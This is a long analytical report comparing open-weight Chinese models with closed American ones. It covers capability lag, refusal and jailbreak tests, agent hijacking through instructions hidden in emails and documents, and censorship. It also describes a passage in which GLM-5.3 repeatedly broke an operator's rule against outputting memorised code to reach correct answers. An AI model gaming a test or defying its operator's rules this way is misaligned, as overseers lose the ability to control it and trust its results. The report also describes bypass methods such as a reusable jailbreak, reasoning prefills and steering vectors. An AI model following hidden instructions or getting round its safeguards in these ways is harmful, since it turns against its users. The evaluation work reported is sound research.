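A rented copy of a model may not perform as well as the version its developer released. One reason is that hosts can round a model's weights to fit it onto fewer chips. Rounding does no harm if the developer has prepared the model for it. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in a four-bit format that takes up about 594 gigabytes, compared with just over a terabyte for earlier K2 models. Moonshot had included the rounding in the last stage of training, so the model learned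 to work with it. A host that rounds another model just as coarsely without that preparation may make it worse.

Hosts also limit how much text a model can take in at once. If the limit is lower than the developer's, an agent on a long task may lose its early notes or stop before it finishes. Faults in the serving software can hurt results as much. A model may write a correct command that the software misreads, so the command never runs and the attempt is scored as a failure. A host or tester may also leave out instructions that the developer recommends, such as Z.ai's mathematics prompt for GLM-5.2.

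The choice of host changes the price. METR found R1 between 5 and 28 times cheaper than comparable closed models, depending on the host, so the most expensive host charged more than five times as much as the cheapest for the same weights. This difference is a reason to check whether the cheaper copies were worse, though it doesn't prove that they were.

Faults like these nearly always lower a score, and they affect open-weight models more than closed ones, which usually run on software their developers control. They could therefore make the lag look longer than it is, especially on private tests, where evaluators rely on outside hosts. These faults, rather than contamination, might explain why Chinese models do worse on private tests.

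CAISI ran V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on its own servers and still found both far behind on PortBench, which suggests that hosting does not fully explain the capability gap. METR reduces the risk of underestimating a model by first trying it on a small set of practice tasks and adjusting the scaffold until failures unrelated to ability disappear.

### Epoch's capability index

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-5 has 150 points on this scale and GPT-5.5 has 158. In May 2026 Epoch estimated that open-weight models had lagged the frontier by an average of four months since January.

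Epoch calculated the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May. It took the highest-scoring open-weight model available that day and found the last date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The lag was the time since that date.

Epoch defines "significantly" by bootstrapping. It repeatedly draws random samples of its benchmark results, allowing repeats, and recalculates every model's score for each sample. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples, which is a generous rule. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's main score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months.

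The best open-weight model at the end of the period was Kimi K2.6, which was released on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November. K2.6 therefore lagged by over eight months compared with GPT-5, or five months compared with Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch's 5% rule may match it with an even later model, because K2.6's margin of error runs from 148 to 159.

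The same ambiguity affects CAISI's figure for V4 Pro, because CAISI measures from GPT-5's release in August 2025. GPT-5.1, released that November, scored no higher than GPT-5 on Epoch's index. Epoch measures from the last date the frontier was still at that level, so the lag it reports could be about three months shorter for a model of the same ability.

Epoch also reports the gap in points, which doesn't depend on matching models by date. The gap averaged 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch's October 2025 estimate was three months and about 7 points. That estimate is an average over nearly three years, so the slightly larger 2026 figure is weak evidence that the gap is widening.

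Epoch gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for public ones. American companies also don't always release their best models. Epoch scores only models with enough public benchmark results, and its May table has no ECI score for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The estimate covers open-weight models from every country, but for early 2026 it effectively reflects Chinese models. K2.6 scored higher than Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max preview (150.2) and far higher than OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b (140.8).

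Epoch AI has since measured narrower skills, including visual and spatial reasoning. A September 2026 test, listed in its *Open-weight models*, used 60 photos of three pieces of IKEA furniture during assembly. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months.

### Artificial Analysis and Kimi K3

Artificial Analysis also combines many tests into one score, its Intelligence Index. The GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026) used the index in *How far behind is open-source AI?* to calculate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The lag is the open-weight model's release date minus the earliest date on which any closed model had scored at least as high.

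In mid-June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model, Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5, had already scored 60. CAISI, whose tests included private ones, estimated that GLM-5.2 was about six months behind.

Kimi K3 arrived in July. One day after the announcement, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that it ranked third on the index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot had not yet released the weights, so this first ranking must have relied on Moonshot's own service. Moonshot had also published 35 benchmark comparisons, in which K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

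FuneralAI, a satirical Chinese blog on the AI industry, read these results cautiously, arguing that K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max were a full generation behind Fable 5. It thought the gap was narrowing for the time being, and that the open question was whether it was four months or six.

### UK AISI's hacking tests

UK AISI made its first public estimate of the lag in hacking in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the leading closed models.

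The larger of UK AISI's two tests consisted of 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. UK AISI sorted the tasks into four difficulty levels. The 18 easiest need a technical background but little security experience, and the eight hardest typically need ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

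GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. A check with a limit of 50 million tokens and all 96 tasks gave the same pairings, so the result doesn't depend on the smaller budget.

The second test measured whether a model could carry out a whole attack. The Last Ones, one of UK AISI's simulated company networks, has about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

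V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the hacking frontier even when released. On this network V4 Pro was therefore more than seven months behind, outside UK AISI's headline range. UK AISI gives the simulated networks less weight because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a stalled model lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long task.

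UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro.

In April 2026 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen, and GLM-5.2 matched only models from before those jumps. The four-to-seven-month lag is counted back from GLM-5.2, so it can't show how long an open-weight model will take to reach Mythos Preview's level.

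Epoch AI found a somewhat longer lag in October. On its hacking index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can turn a known weakness into a working attack, according to Epoch's analysis of Mythos Preview.

Even a model that far behind can be dangerous. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six Firefox releases by working from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Each attack cost about $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim.

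### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | Models | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Long computer tasks, mostly private | About 7, counted from the report |
| UK AISI, internal tests in 2025 | Open-weight models released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight, average since 2023 | Many skills | 3 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, public and private | About 8 |
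| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight, average since January | Many skills | 4, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis's index | 3.4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Nine benchmarks, public and private | About 6 overall, 4 in hacking |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Best open-weight | Furniture assembly | About 7 |
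| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

Not all of these estimates are independent. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, bases its estimate of a general lag of four to eight months on other organisations' data.

The shortest lags come from broad indices that draw mainly on public benchmarks, and the longer ones mostly come from evaluators with private tasks. Developers tuning their models for public tests, deliberately or not, would produce this pattern. Faulty hosts could also produce some of it, but not in CAISI's case.

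The lag in hacking isn't consistently longer or shorter than the lag in other skills. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than overall, but V4 Pro did especially badly on CAISI's hacking tests. UK AISI's estimates of GLM-5.2's lag differed by almost three months depending on whether the tasks were short exercises or attacks on whole networks.

The best open-weight model has usually also been the best Chinese model in 2026, so it has made little difference which one is used to measure the gap. If Alibaba, ByteDance or another company kept a much stronger model closed, an estimate based on open-weight models would overstate China's lag.

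All of these estimates rely on release dates, which can be misleading because developers finish training a model some time before they release it. If an American company holds a model back for months of safety testing and a Chinese company releases its model at once, the gap between them will look smaller than it is. Outsiders rarely know when training ended, so they cannot correct for this reliably.

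### The gap in November 2026

In November Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's index with 65 points. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, the highest of any Chinese or open-weight model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored between the two.

The 18-point gap is twice the 9 points between Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 in June, but the two figures aren't comparable. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method and added tests on which Chinese models do worse, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. Some of the increase may come from the new tests, although Tom's Hardware also credits the American companies with a jump in ability.

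The same article projects that the lag could grow to as much as nine months. It starts from Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months and assumes that Chinese developers will fall further behind because of tighter export controls on chips and stronger American defences against distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). The article gives no calculation for the extra months. It also presents Epoch's figure of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 as a gap in general intelligence, although Epoch measured only hacking.

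Epoch's October figure is the most recent measured lag in the table, which predates Fable 5.2. The broad estimates of four to eight months date from May to July, before either Fable 5.2 or Kimi K3.1 Pro came out.

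## Tests of safeguards and misuse

A model six months behind the frontier can still help a criminal if it complies with harmful requests, so evaluators also test what Chinese models refuse to do. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026 and found published safety results for only 31, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Nine of those results were available at or before launch. The companies may have run other tests privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. But for most Chinese models, any public evidence about safety has to come from outsiders.

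### What a refusal test measures

To test refusals, an evaluator sends a model a list of harmful requests and counts how many it answers, often using another model to grade the answers. The evaluator may then repeat the requests with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make the model answer requests it would normally refuse.

A test on downloaded weights counts only the model's own refusals, which are also the only safeguard facing someone who runs a private copy to write malware. The developer's own app may block more harmful requests, because a filter can stop a request that the model would have answered.

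DeepSeek's defence of its safety record relies on this difference. According to *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, published in the China Media Project research group's newsletter Lingua Sinica, DeepSeek's technical papers report a jailbreak rate up to three times higher than that of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek claims that a separate "risk control system" solves the problem. Lingua Sinica's staff tried a jailbreak on DeepSeek's website, where the system was presumably running, and within about five minutes had instructions for making drugs, poisons and explosives. Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max chatbot gave similar answers. OpenAI closed the testers' accounts after a single prompt of this kind.

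These informal trials don't give a failure rate, but they suggest that any filters in the two Chinese apps were easy to get past. Measuring a filter's effect requires testing the same model with and without it. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared Moonshot's own service, which had a filter, with a copy of the official weights that another company hosted without one. But Agarwal also turned off the model's reasoning in the unfiltered copy, so either change could explain a difference between the two.

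### Jailbreaks of DeepSeek's models

The best-known result comes from CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek. NIST announced that DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models evaluated. TechRepublic gives ranges of 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the American models on requests such as phishing and malware.

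Other groups have tested DeepSeek's models and reached very different results. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's FlagEval evaluation project, used 120 plain harmful requests and 96 jailbreak prompts. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) compared many models, with and without jailbreaks, on topics such as privacy, hate speech and illegal activity. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine tested V4 Pro for the AI safety organisation FAR.AI on requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism.

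| Study | DeepSeek model | Success of plain harmful requests (%) | Success of jailbreaks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FlagEval Findings Report* | V3-0324 | 31 | 67 |
| *FlagEval Findings Report* | R1-0528 | 30 | 40 |
| *FlagEval Findings Report* | V3.1 | 28 | 34 |
| *ForesightSafety Bench* | V3.2 | 0.3 | 10 |
| *ForesightSafety Bench* | V3.2-Speciale | 12 | 45 |
| Struppek and colleagues | V4 Pro | 0 | 98 to 100 |

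CAISI and FlagEval both tested R1-0528 and reported jailbreak rates of 94% and 40%, respectively. They used different requests and different scoring. FlagEval's rate is also an average over variants of several known jailbreak techniques, and the weak ones lowered it, whereas CAISI's 94% comes from one technique that worked well.

Such an average can be misleading. Only about 10% of the jailbreaks in *ForesightSafety Bench* worked on V3.2. Yet one of the three attacks that Struppek and colleagues used on V4 Pro was a jailbreak written for V3.2 and shared on social media, and it worked on the newer model every time without any changes. An attacker needs only one working jailbreak and can reuse it for every request, so the best attack is a better guide to deliberate misuse than the average. The average is more useful for predicting what careless or curious users will get.

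DeepSeek's models seem to have become better at refusing harmful requests made without a jailbreak. About 30% of these requests succeeded against the three models in FlagEval's report, 0.3% against V3.2 and none against V4 Pro, which would therefore have had a perfect score on a test without jailbreaks. The questions differed from study to study, however. When jailbroken, V4 Pro kept nearly all its skill in biology, chemistry and programming, according to Struppek and colleagues, who put the work needed for each attack at between 15 minutes and two and a half hours.

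They ran their attacks through DeepSeek's own API, so whatever filters DeepSeek applies there did not stop the attacks. Their study covers only V4 Pro and gives no comparable rate for an American model. *ForesightSafety Bench* tested American models and found that jailbreaks almost never succeeded against Anthropic's Claude models.

DeepSeek's safeguards differ between V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale, a variant built for difficult reasoning. Speciale answered 12% of harmful requests without a jailbreak. A company that has tested one DeepSeek model has therefore learned little about the safeguards of the next one.

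### Hijacked agents

Unlike a jailbreak, in which the user wants the harmful answer, agent hijacking is an attack on the user. An attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or document, and an AI agent that reads them while working for the user follows them instead of the user's instructions.

CAISI tested agents running on DeepSeek's models in a simulated environment. NIST reported that agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those running on American frontier models. Some agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, or passed on the user's login details.

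A ratio like this can look dramatic when the comparison group's rate is close to zero, so the underlying percentages are more informative. They also show a large difference. R1 tried to pass on two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, against 4% for the American models, according to TechRepublic. V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of cases and GPT-5 in none, according to Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns*.

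GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026. CAISI used HijackEval, a private test in which the agent handles invented emails, calendar entries and documents. It hid instructions for four malicious tasks in each of these three places, choosing from 31 published attacks. For each model and each pairing of task and hiding place, CAISI picked the attack that succeeded most often on one set of scenarios and then measured its success rate on another, since a real attacker might also test attacks in advance. None of the published attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

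Developers can train their models against published attacks, so this result may partly reflect preparation, as high scores on public benchmarks may. CAISI therefore also used an automated system that invents new attacks against each model and keeps the best one so far. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This test covered only one malicious task, hidden in one place, with five runs, so it is weak evidence for ranking models with similar results.

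CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. They succeeded at least once against every model, but the number of successes varied sharply between models. More capable models were not always more secure. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models often worked on less resistant ones, but not the other way round.

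Open weights can both help and hurt defenses against hijacking. A company that runs its own copy of GLM-5.2 has good reason to keep the model's resistance to hijacking and add monitoring, so a test of the weights alone measures a baseline that the company can improve on. But attackers can also download the weights and practice on them for as long as they like without Z.ai seeing the attempts, whereas attempts on a closed model go through its operator's servers, where the operator may notice them.

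### What GLM-5.2 refuses

GLM-5.2 also refused most malicious hacking questions. CAISI wrote 30 requests on subjects such as sabotage, attack software and evading security tools, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It then tried 30 public jailbreaks on every model and reported the most effective for each. GLM-5.2 fully answered only a small share of the requests, with or without a jailbreak.

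CAISI also scored how much relevant detail each answer contained, because a jailbroken model may agree to help and then write something useless. The best jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. For safety, that is a much better result than V4 Pro's in the FAR.AI study, but the two groups used different attacks.

GLM-5.2 did not refuse when it was given tasks to carry out instead of questions to answer. CAISI tested it on ten ExploitBench tasks, each of which asks the model to turn a known browser flaw into a working attack. The model could take up to 300 turns, and it never refused. CAISI concludes that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with cyberattacks when the request, as in these tasks, does not state a criminal purpose.

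It is debatable whether that counts as a failure. Security staff build such attacks to find out how serious a flaw is, and a model that refused would be less useful to them. Refusals trained into the weights can depend only on the text the model receives, and an honest tester and a thief may type the same text. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can also check who is using it. Ding and Anderson report that Anthropic has kept Mythos Preview out of general release and offers it to selected organisations for defensive work. Z.ai cannot check who is using downloaded copies of GLM-5.2.

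GLM-5.3, the successor model, behaves the same way. Irregular ran its official release through 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents, each requiring several dependent steps. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate, non-identical assessment.

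An operator might instead try to restrain the model with written rules. Irregular tested this by forbidding GLM-5.3 to output code it remembered from training, but the model repeatedly did so anyway to reach the right answer. Help Net Security reports that in a related test without that rule, remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. The task was to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source software. A model that remembers the original code can spot the change, so such tests can overstate its skill at finding flaws in code it has never seen. Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code too.

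GLM-5.2's safeguards were weakest in biology. The model answered sensitive questions more often than the American models did, with and without jailbreaks, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI keeps the questions private and scores only whether a model complies and how much detail it gives. It does not check whether the answers are correct, so a useless protocol can score as high as one that would work. The results therefore don't show how much GLM-5.2 would help a would-be attacker.

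### Why the results are a lower bound

CAISI describes these results as a lower bound because it did not test any copy with the trained refusals removed. Misuse of such a copy is limited by what the model can do.

*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic researchers altered the weights of GLM-5.3 to weaken its refusals, and the model could still do most of its normal tasks. Anthropic sells access to closed models and benefits if customers distrust open ones, but anyone can download the GLM-5.3 weights, so other laboratories can check the claim.

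GLM-5.3 is already highly capable at hacking. In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, it built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Kumari describes a case in which the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into a working attack. The attack took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing, and cost $20.40. On this evidence, GLM-5.3 is much closer to Mythos Preview than GLM-5.2 was in CAISI's July report, although CAISI counted partial progress and Anthropic counted only finished attacks.

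For a self-hosted model, capability tests such as ExploitBench are also misuse tests. Refusal tests still show what an unskilled user can get from the model as released, and how much care the developer took. Capability scores may understate what the model can do, because a skilled attacker can write better tools around it or train it further on attack code.

Developers also can't patch the copies of an open-weight model that people already have, as Struppek and colleagues point out. A company can block a new jailbreak for all users of a model on its own servers, but releasing a safer version of an open-weight model helps only those who choose to switch.

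The developer's best chance to act is therefore before release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. Later results from Irregular and Anthropic suggest that the delay did little to stop the model from helping with attacks, but outsiders never had the earlier version to compare. Z.ai also warned organisations about flaws in their systems before the release, according to Ding and Anderson. That could reduce the harm even if every refusal fails, because attackers can't exploit flaws that the organisations have fixed.

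Tencent and Moonshot went further by reducing their models' hacking skills before release, which lowers the limit on what the models can do. It is uncertain how long the reduction would last, because someone with the weights could try to train the skills back in. Outsiders can also make a model safer. According to TechRepublic, Huawei worked with Zhejiang University on a version of DeepSeek's R1 that Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats. However, criminals have no reason to choose this version over the original.

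Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson. Ding and Anderson don't say whether the hackers ran their own copies or had to get around any refusals.

### Comparing filtered and unfiltered models

For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested the safeguards of Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their operators' filters on, as the public gets them. It tested the Chinese models, including GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, with no added filters. The American scores therefore reflect an extra layer of protection.

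Testing Opus 4.8 with filters against GLM-5.2 without them is a fair comparison of what a malicious user can obtain. Anyone with the hardware can download GLM-5.2 and run it without filters, but nobody outside Anthropic can do that with Opus 4.8. An evaluator who added a filter to GLM-5.2 would be testing a setup that an attacker has no reason to use.

CAISI's comparison is a poor measure of how well the developers trained their models. GLM-5.2 may answer more biology questions than Opus 4.8 because Z.ai trained it less carefully, or because a separate filter blocked questions that Opus itself would have answered. CAISI had versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without system-level filters, which it used in its capability tests. Running the biology questions on those versions too would have shown how much the filters contributed.

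An American open-weight model would be another useful comparison because it also comes without filters. The 2025 DeepSeek evaluation included one, OpenAI's gpt-oss, among its four American models. If TechRepublic's 5 to 12% range for American models under jailbreaks includes gpt-oss, trained refusals alone can resist jailbreaks far better than DeepSeek's did, and filters explain little of the gap between DeepSeek and the American models.

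The bare-weights result is also too pessimistic for a company that wants to use GLM-5.2 responsibly, because the company can add its own filters or buy access from a host that has them. It would then have to pay for that protection and test it, which Anthropic and OpenAI do for their customers.

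## Censorship measured from outside and inside the model

Chinese models also avoid questions that are awkward for Beijing but harmless to answer, such as what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. Developers have a legal reason to build them this way, because China's 2023 Interim Measures require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content "harming the nation's image". Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), explain that a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering such a service to the public.

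A company can comply with censorship rules by filtering on its servers, by training the model to avoid certain subjects, or both. As with refusals of harmful requests, only the trained behavior comes with the downloaded weights.

### CAISI's score

CAISI's CCP alignment score is the average percentage of Chinese Communist Party talking points that a model's answers agree with. Each question comes with "narrative flags" for the talking points an answer might repeat, so an answer that agreed with one of five flags would score 20%. For the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI used 190 open-ended questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and Chinese, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

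NIST announced that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. The absolute rates were low. TechRepublic reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with 5% of the talking points in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. CAISI, the NIST center that tested the models, ran the weights itself, so DeepSeek's server filters can't have caused the difference.

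In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking for censorship in four languages. The model scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and very little in Spanish and Arabic. Its Chinese score was about the same as that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested.

CAISI enlarged its set of questions and flags between the two reports and warns that the scores are not directly comparable, so Kimi's 26% and V3.1's 12% do not show that Kimi is twice as censored. If Chinese models tend to repeat the Party's position on the new questions, every Chinese model's score would rise without any change in the models. Kimi can be compared with R1-0528 because CAISI ran both on the larger set.

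The score probably misses some censorship too. A plain refusal repeats no talking point, so a model that refused every question might score close to zero. Pan and Xu counted refusals instead, asking nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics in 100 separate conversations per model. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek's model refused about 36% of the time and Baichuan's 60%, while the non-Chinese models refused 0 to 2.8% of the time.

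Pan and Xu also counted answers that missed the main point entirely. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

### Filters on the server and training in the weights

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, looked for filters in five Chinese web apps: Baidu's chatbot, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. With three experts on Chinese censorship, they wrote 80 sensitive questions, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. In March 2025 a program typed every question into every app five times while the researchers decrypted the traffic between the browser and each company's servers.

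They found filters on the question, on the app's web search, and on the answer. The question filters in DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao blocked the same questions every time. The answer filters were much less reliable. Only 29 of the 349 questions that triggered an answer filter did so in all five runs, according to a summary of the study by Lantern, which makes software for getting around internet blocks. Sometimes the servers had sent nearly the whole answer to the browser before an error message replaced it. The models had therefore written text that their operators did not want to show, which suggests that the companies did not find training alone sufficient.

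| Where the censorship happens | What a user sees | Present in a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on the question | An error instead of an answer | No |
| Filter on the web search | No trace of some results that the servers found | No |
| Filter on the answer | An answer that appears and then vanishes | No |
| Trained refusal | A polite refusal, often without any reasoning | Yes |
| Trained party line | A fluent answer that gives the official position | Yes |

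An outsider who can use only the API often can't tell whether censorship comes from a model's training or from filters. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of models' positions on Taiwan, run through the reseller OpenRouter. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max returned error codes for some sensitive questions, which points to a server filter. But when the model did answer, the testers couldn't separate the effect of training from that of other filters.

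A clean comparison would send the same questions to DeepSeek's API and to a downloaded copy of the same version. The closest to this is a pair of studies that tested R1 in different ways. In the first, *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) used DeepSeek's API to ask R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics from an archive of censored articles kept by China Digital Times, an independent media organisation.

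For 12 topics (1.9%) the API returned no answer, sending the error message "Content Exists Risk" for four and a blank for eight. For another 72 topics (11%), R1 reasoned about the subject and then gave an answer that contained none of the topic's words. Neither happened on 20 control topics, such as global warming and the death of Queen Elizabeth II. The method requires reading a model's reasoning, which Alibaba encrypts in its closed Qwen4-Max.

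In the second study, *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found that R1 censors itself even when run without DeepSeek's servers. They took sensitive subjects from the same archive and collected questions about them from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They removed questions that any of three American models treated as harmful. From the rest, they kept the 10,030 that R1 censored. For 97% of these questions, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer praising China's position. It refused to answer the other 3%.

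That set contains only censored questions, so it can't be used to measure how often R1 censors. Naseh and colleagues therefore generated 30 new questions on each of 96 subjects. R1 censored every question on 66 of the subjects. The lowest rate, 67%, was for the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrial campaign that ended in famine.

The two studies tested the same model with topics from the same archive, but Qiu and colleagues found censorship on about 13% of topics, while Naseh and colleagues found it on nearly all of them. Much of the difference comes from their definitions. Qiu and colleagues counted an answer as censored only if it used none of the words in the topic, so an answer repeating Beijing's position on Taiwan would not count. Naseh and colleagues did count such answers.

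These results suggest that the weights account for most of R1's censorship, though they don't show how much each layer adds. The API refused to return anything for under 2% of topics, while the weights avoided most sensitive subjects without any filter. The extra training that turned DeepSeek's general model V3 into the reasoning model R1 also seems to have made it stricter. When Naseh and colleagues sent the 10,030 questions to V3 on Microsoft's cloud, it censored only 13% of them.

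Trained censorship also varies by language. When Naseh and colleagues translated their questions, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. The China Media Project (2025) also found that Chinese models lean further towards the official line in Chinese than in other languages. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, by contrast, describes a test of three Chinese chatbots on around 30 topics in which answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin. This may be because chatbots run behind filters, which may block a subject in any language. Such a small, informal comparison may also have missed differences of degree.

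### Finding the suppression inside the model

With the weights, researchers can also look for the internal signal that precedes a censored answer. In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) studied three distilled versions of R1, smaller Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. They tested the models on 1,455 questions that other researchers expected the Chinese government to object to. The models skipped their reasoning on 60 to 75% of these questions, compared with at most 5% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones. They openly refused 25 to 44% of the sensitive questions, and on many of the others they skipped the reasoning and gave an answer close to the government's position.

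Cyberey and Evans call this "thought suppression". It is easy to measure because it depends on a single token. After the marker that opens the reasoning, the model writes two line breaks if it is going to skip the reasoning and one if it is going to reason. Each question therefore gets the score

s = p(two line breaks) − p(one line break),

which is close to 1 when the model is about to skip its reasoning and close to −1 when it is about to reason.

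They then recorded the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, at the last token of each question. They averaged the states for questions with high scores, did the same for questions with low scores, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction v in the space of internal states, along which a state moves as suppression becomes more likely. While the model answers, they replace each state h with

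h′ = h − proj(h) + λv*,

where proj(h) is the part of h that lies along v, measured from a neutral reference point, and v* is v scaled to the strength of full suppression. Setting λ to 0 removes the signal, a positive λ adds suppression and a negative λ pushes the model to reason.

The method worked on the 7-billion-parameter model. At λ = 0, the model was about equally likely to skip its reasoning or start it, as predicted. At λ = −1, it listed reasons why the Tiananmen protests are taboo in China, including government censorship.

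The Taiwan example is harder to interpret. The unaltered model repeated the One-China principle. At λ = −0.5 it called the issue complex, and at λ = −1.5 it called Taiwan an independent nation. The change shows that censorship training had affected the first answer, but it doesn't show that the model would have given the last one without that training, because a strong enough adjustment can move a model past neutral.

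Naseh and colleagues bypassed R1's censorship without editing its internal states. They started R1's reasoning with the words "Okay, the user is asking", repeating them if necessary. R1 then reasoned and gave a full answer to 97.9% of the 10,030 questions.

The same study also tested DeepSeek's distilled models and found censorship in at most 0.3% of answers, compared with 60 to 75% in Cyberey and Evans's study. Naseh and colleagues had removed questions that American models treat as harmful, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The prompt format may explain it. DeepSeek recommends forcing the model to begin its reasoning, whereas Cyberey and Evans left the model free to skip it. If Naseh and colleagues followed DeepSeek's advice, they would have prevented the behaviour that Cyberey and Evans measured. Censorship rates for self-hosted models therefore mean little unless the tester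 reports exactly how each prompt began.

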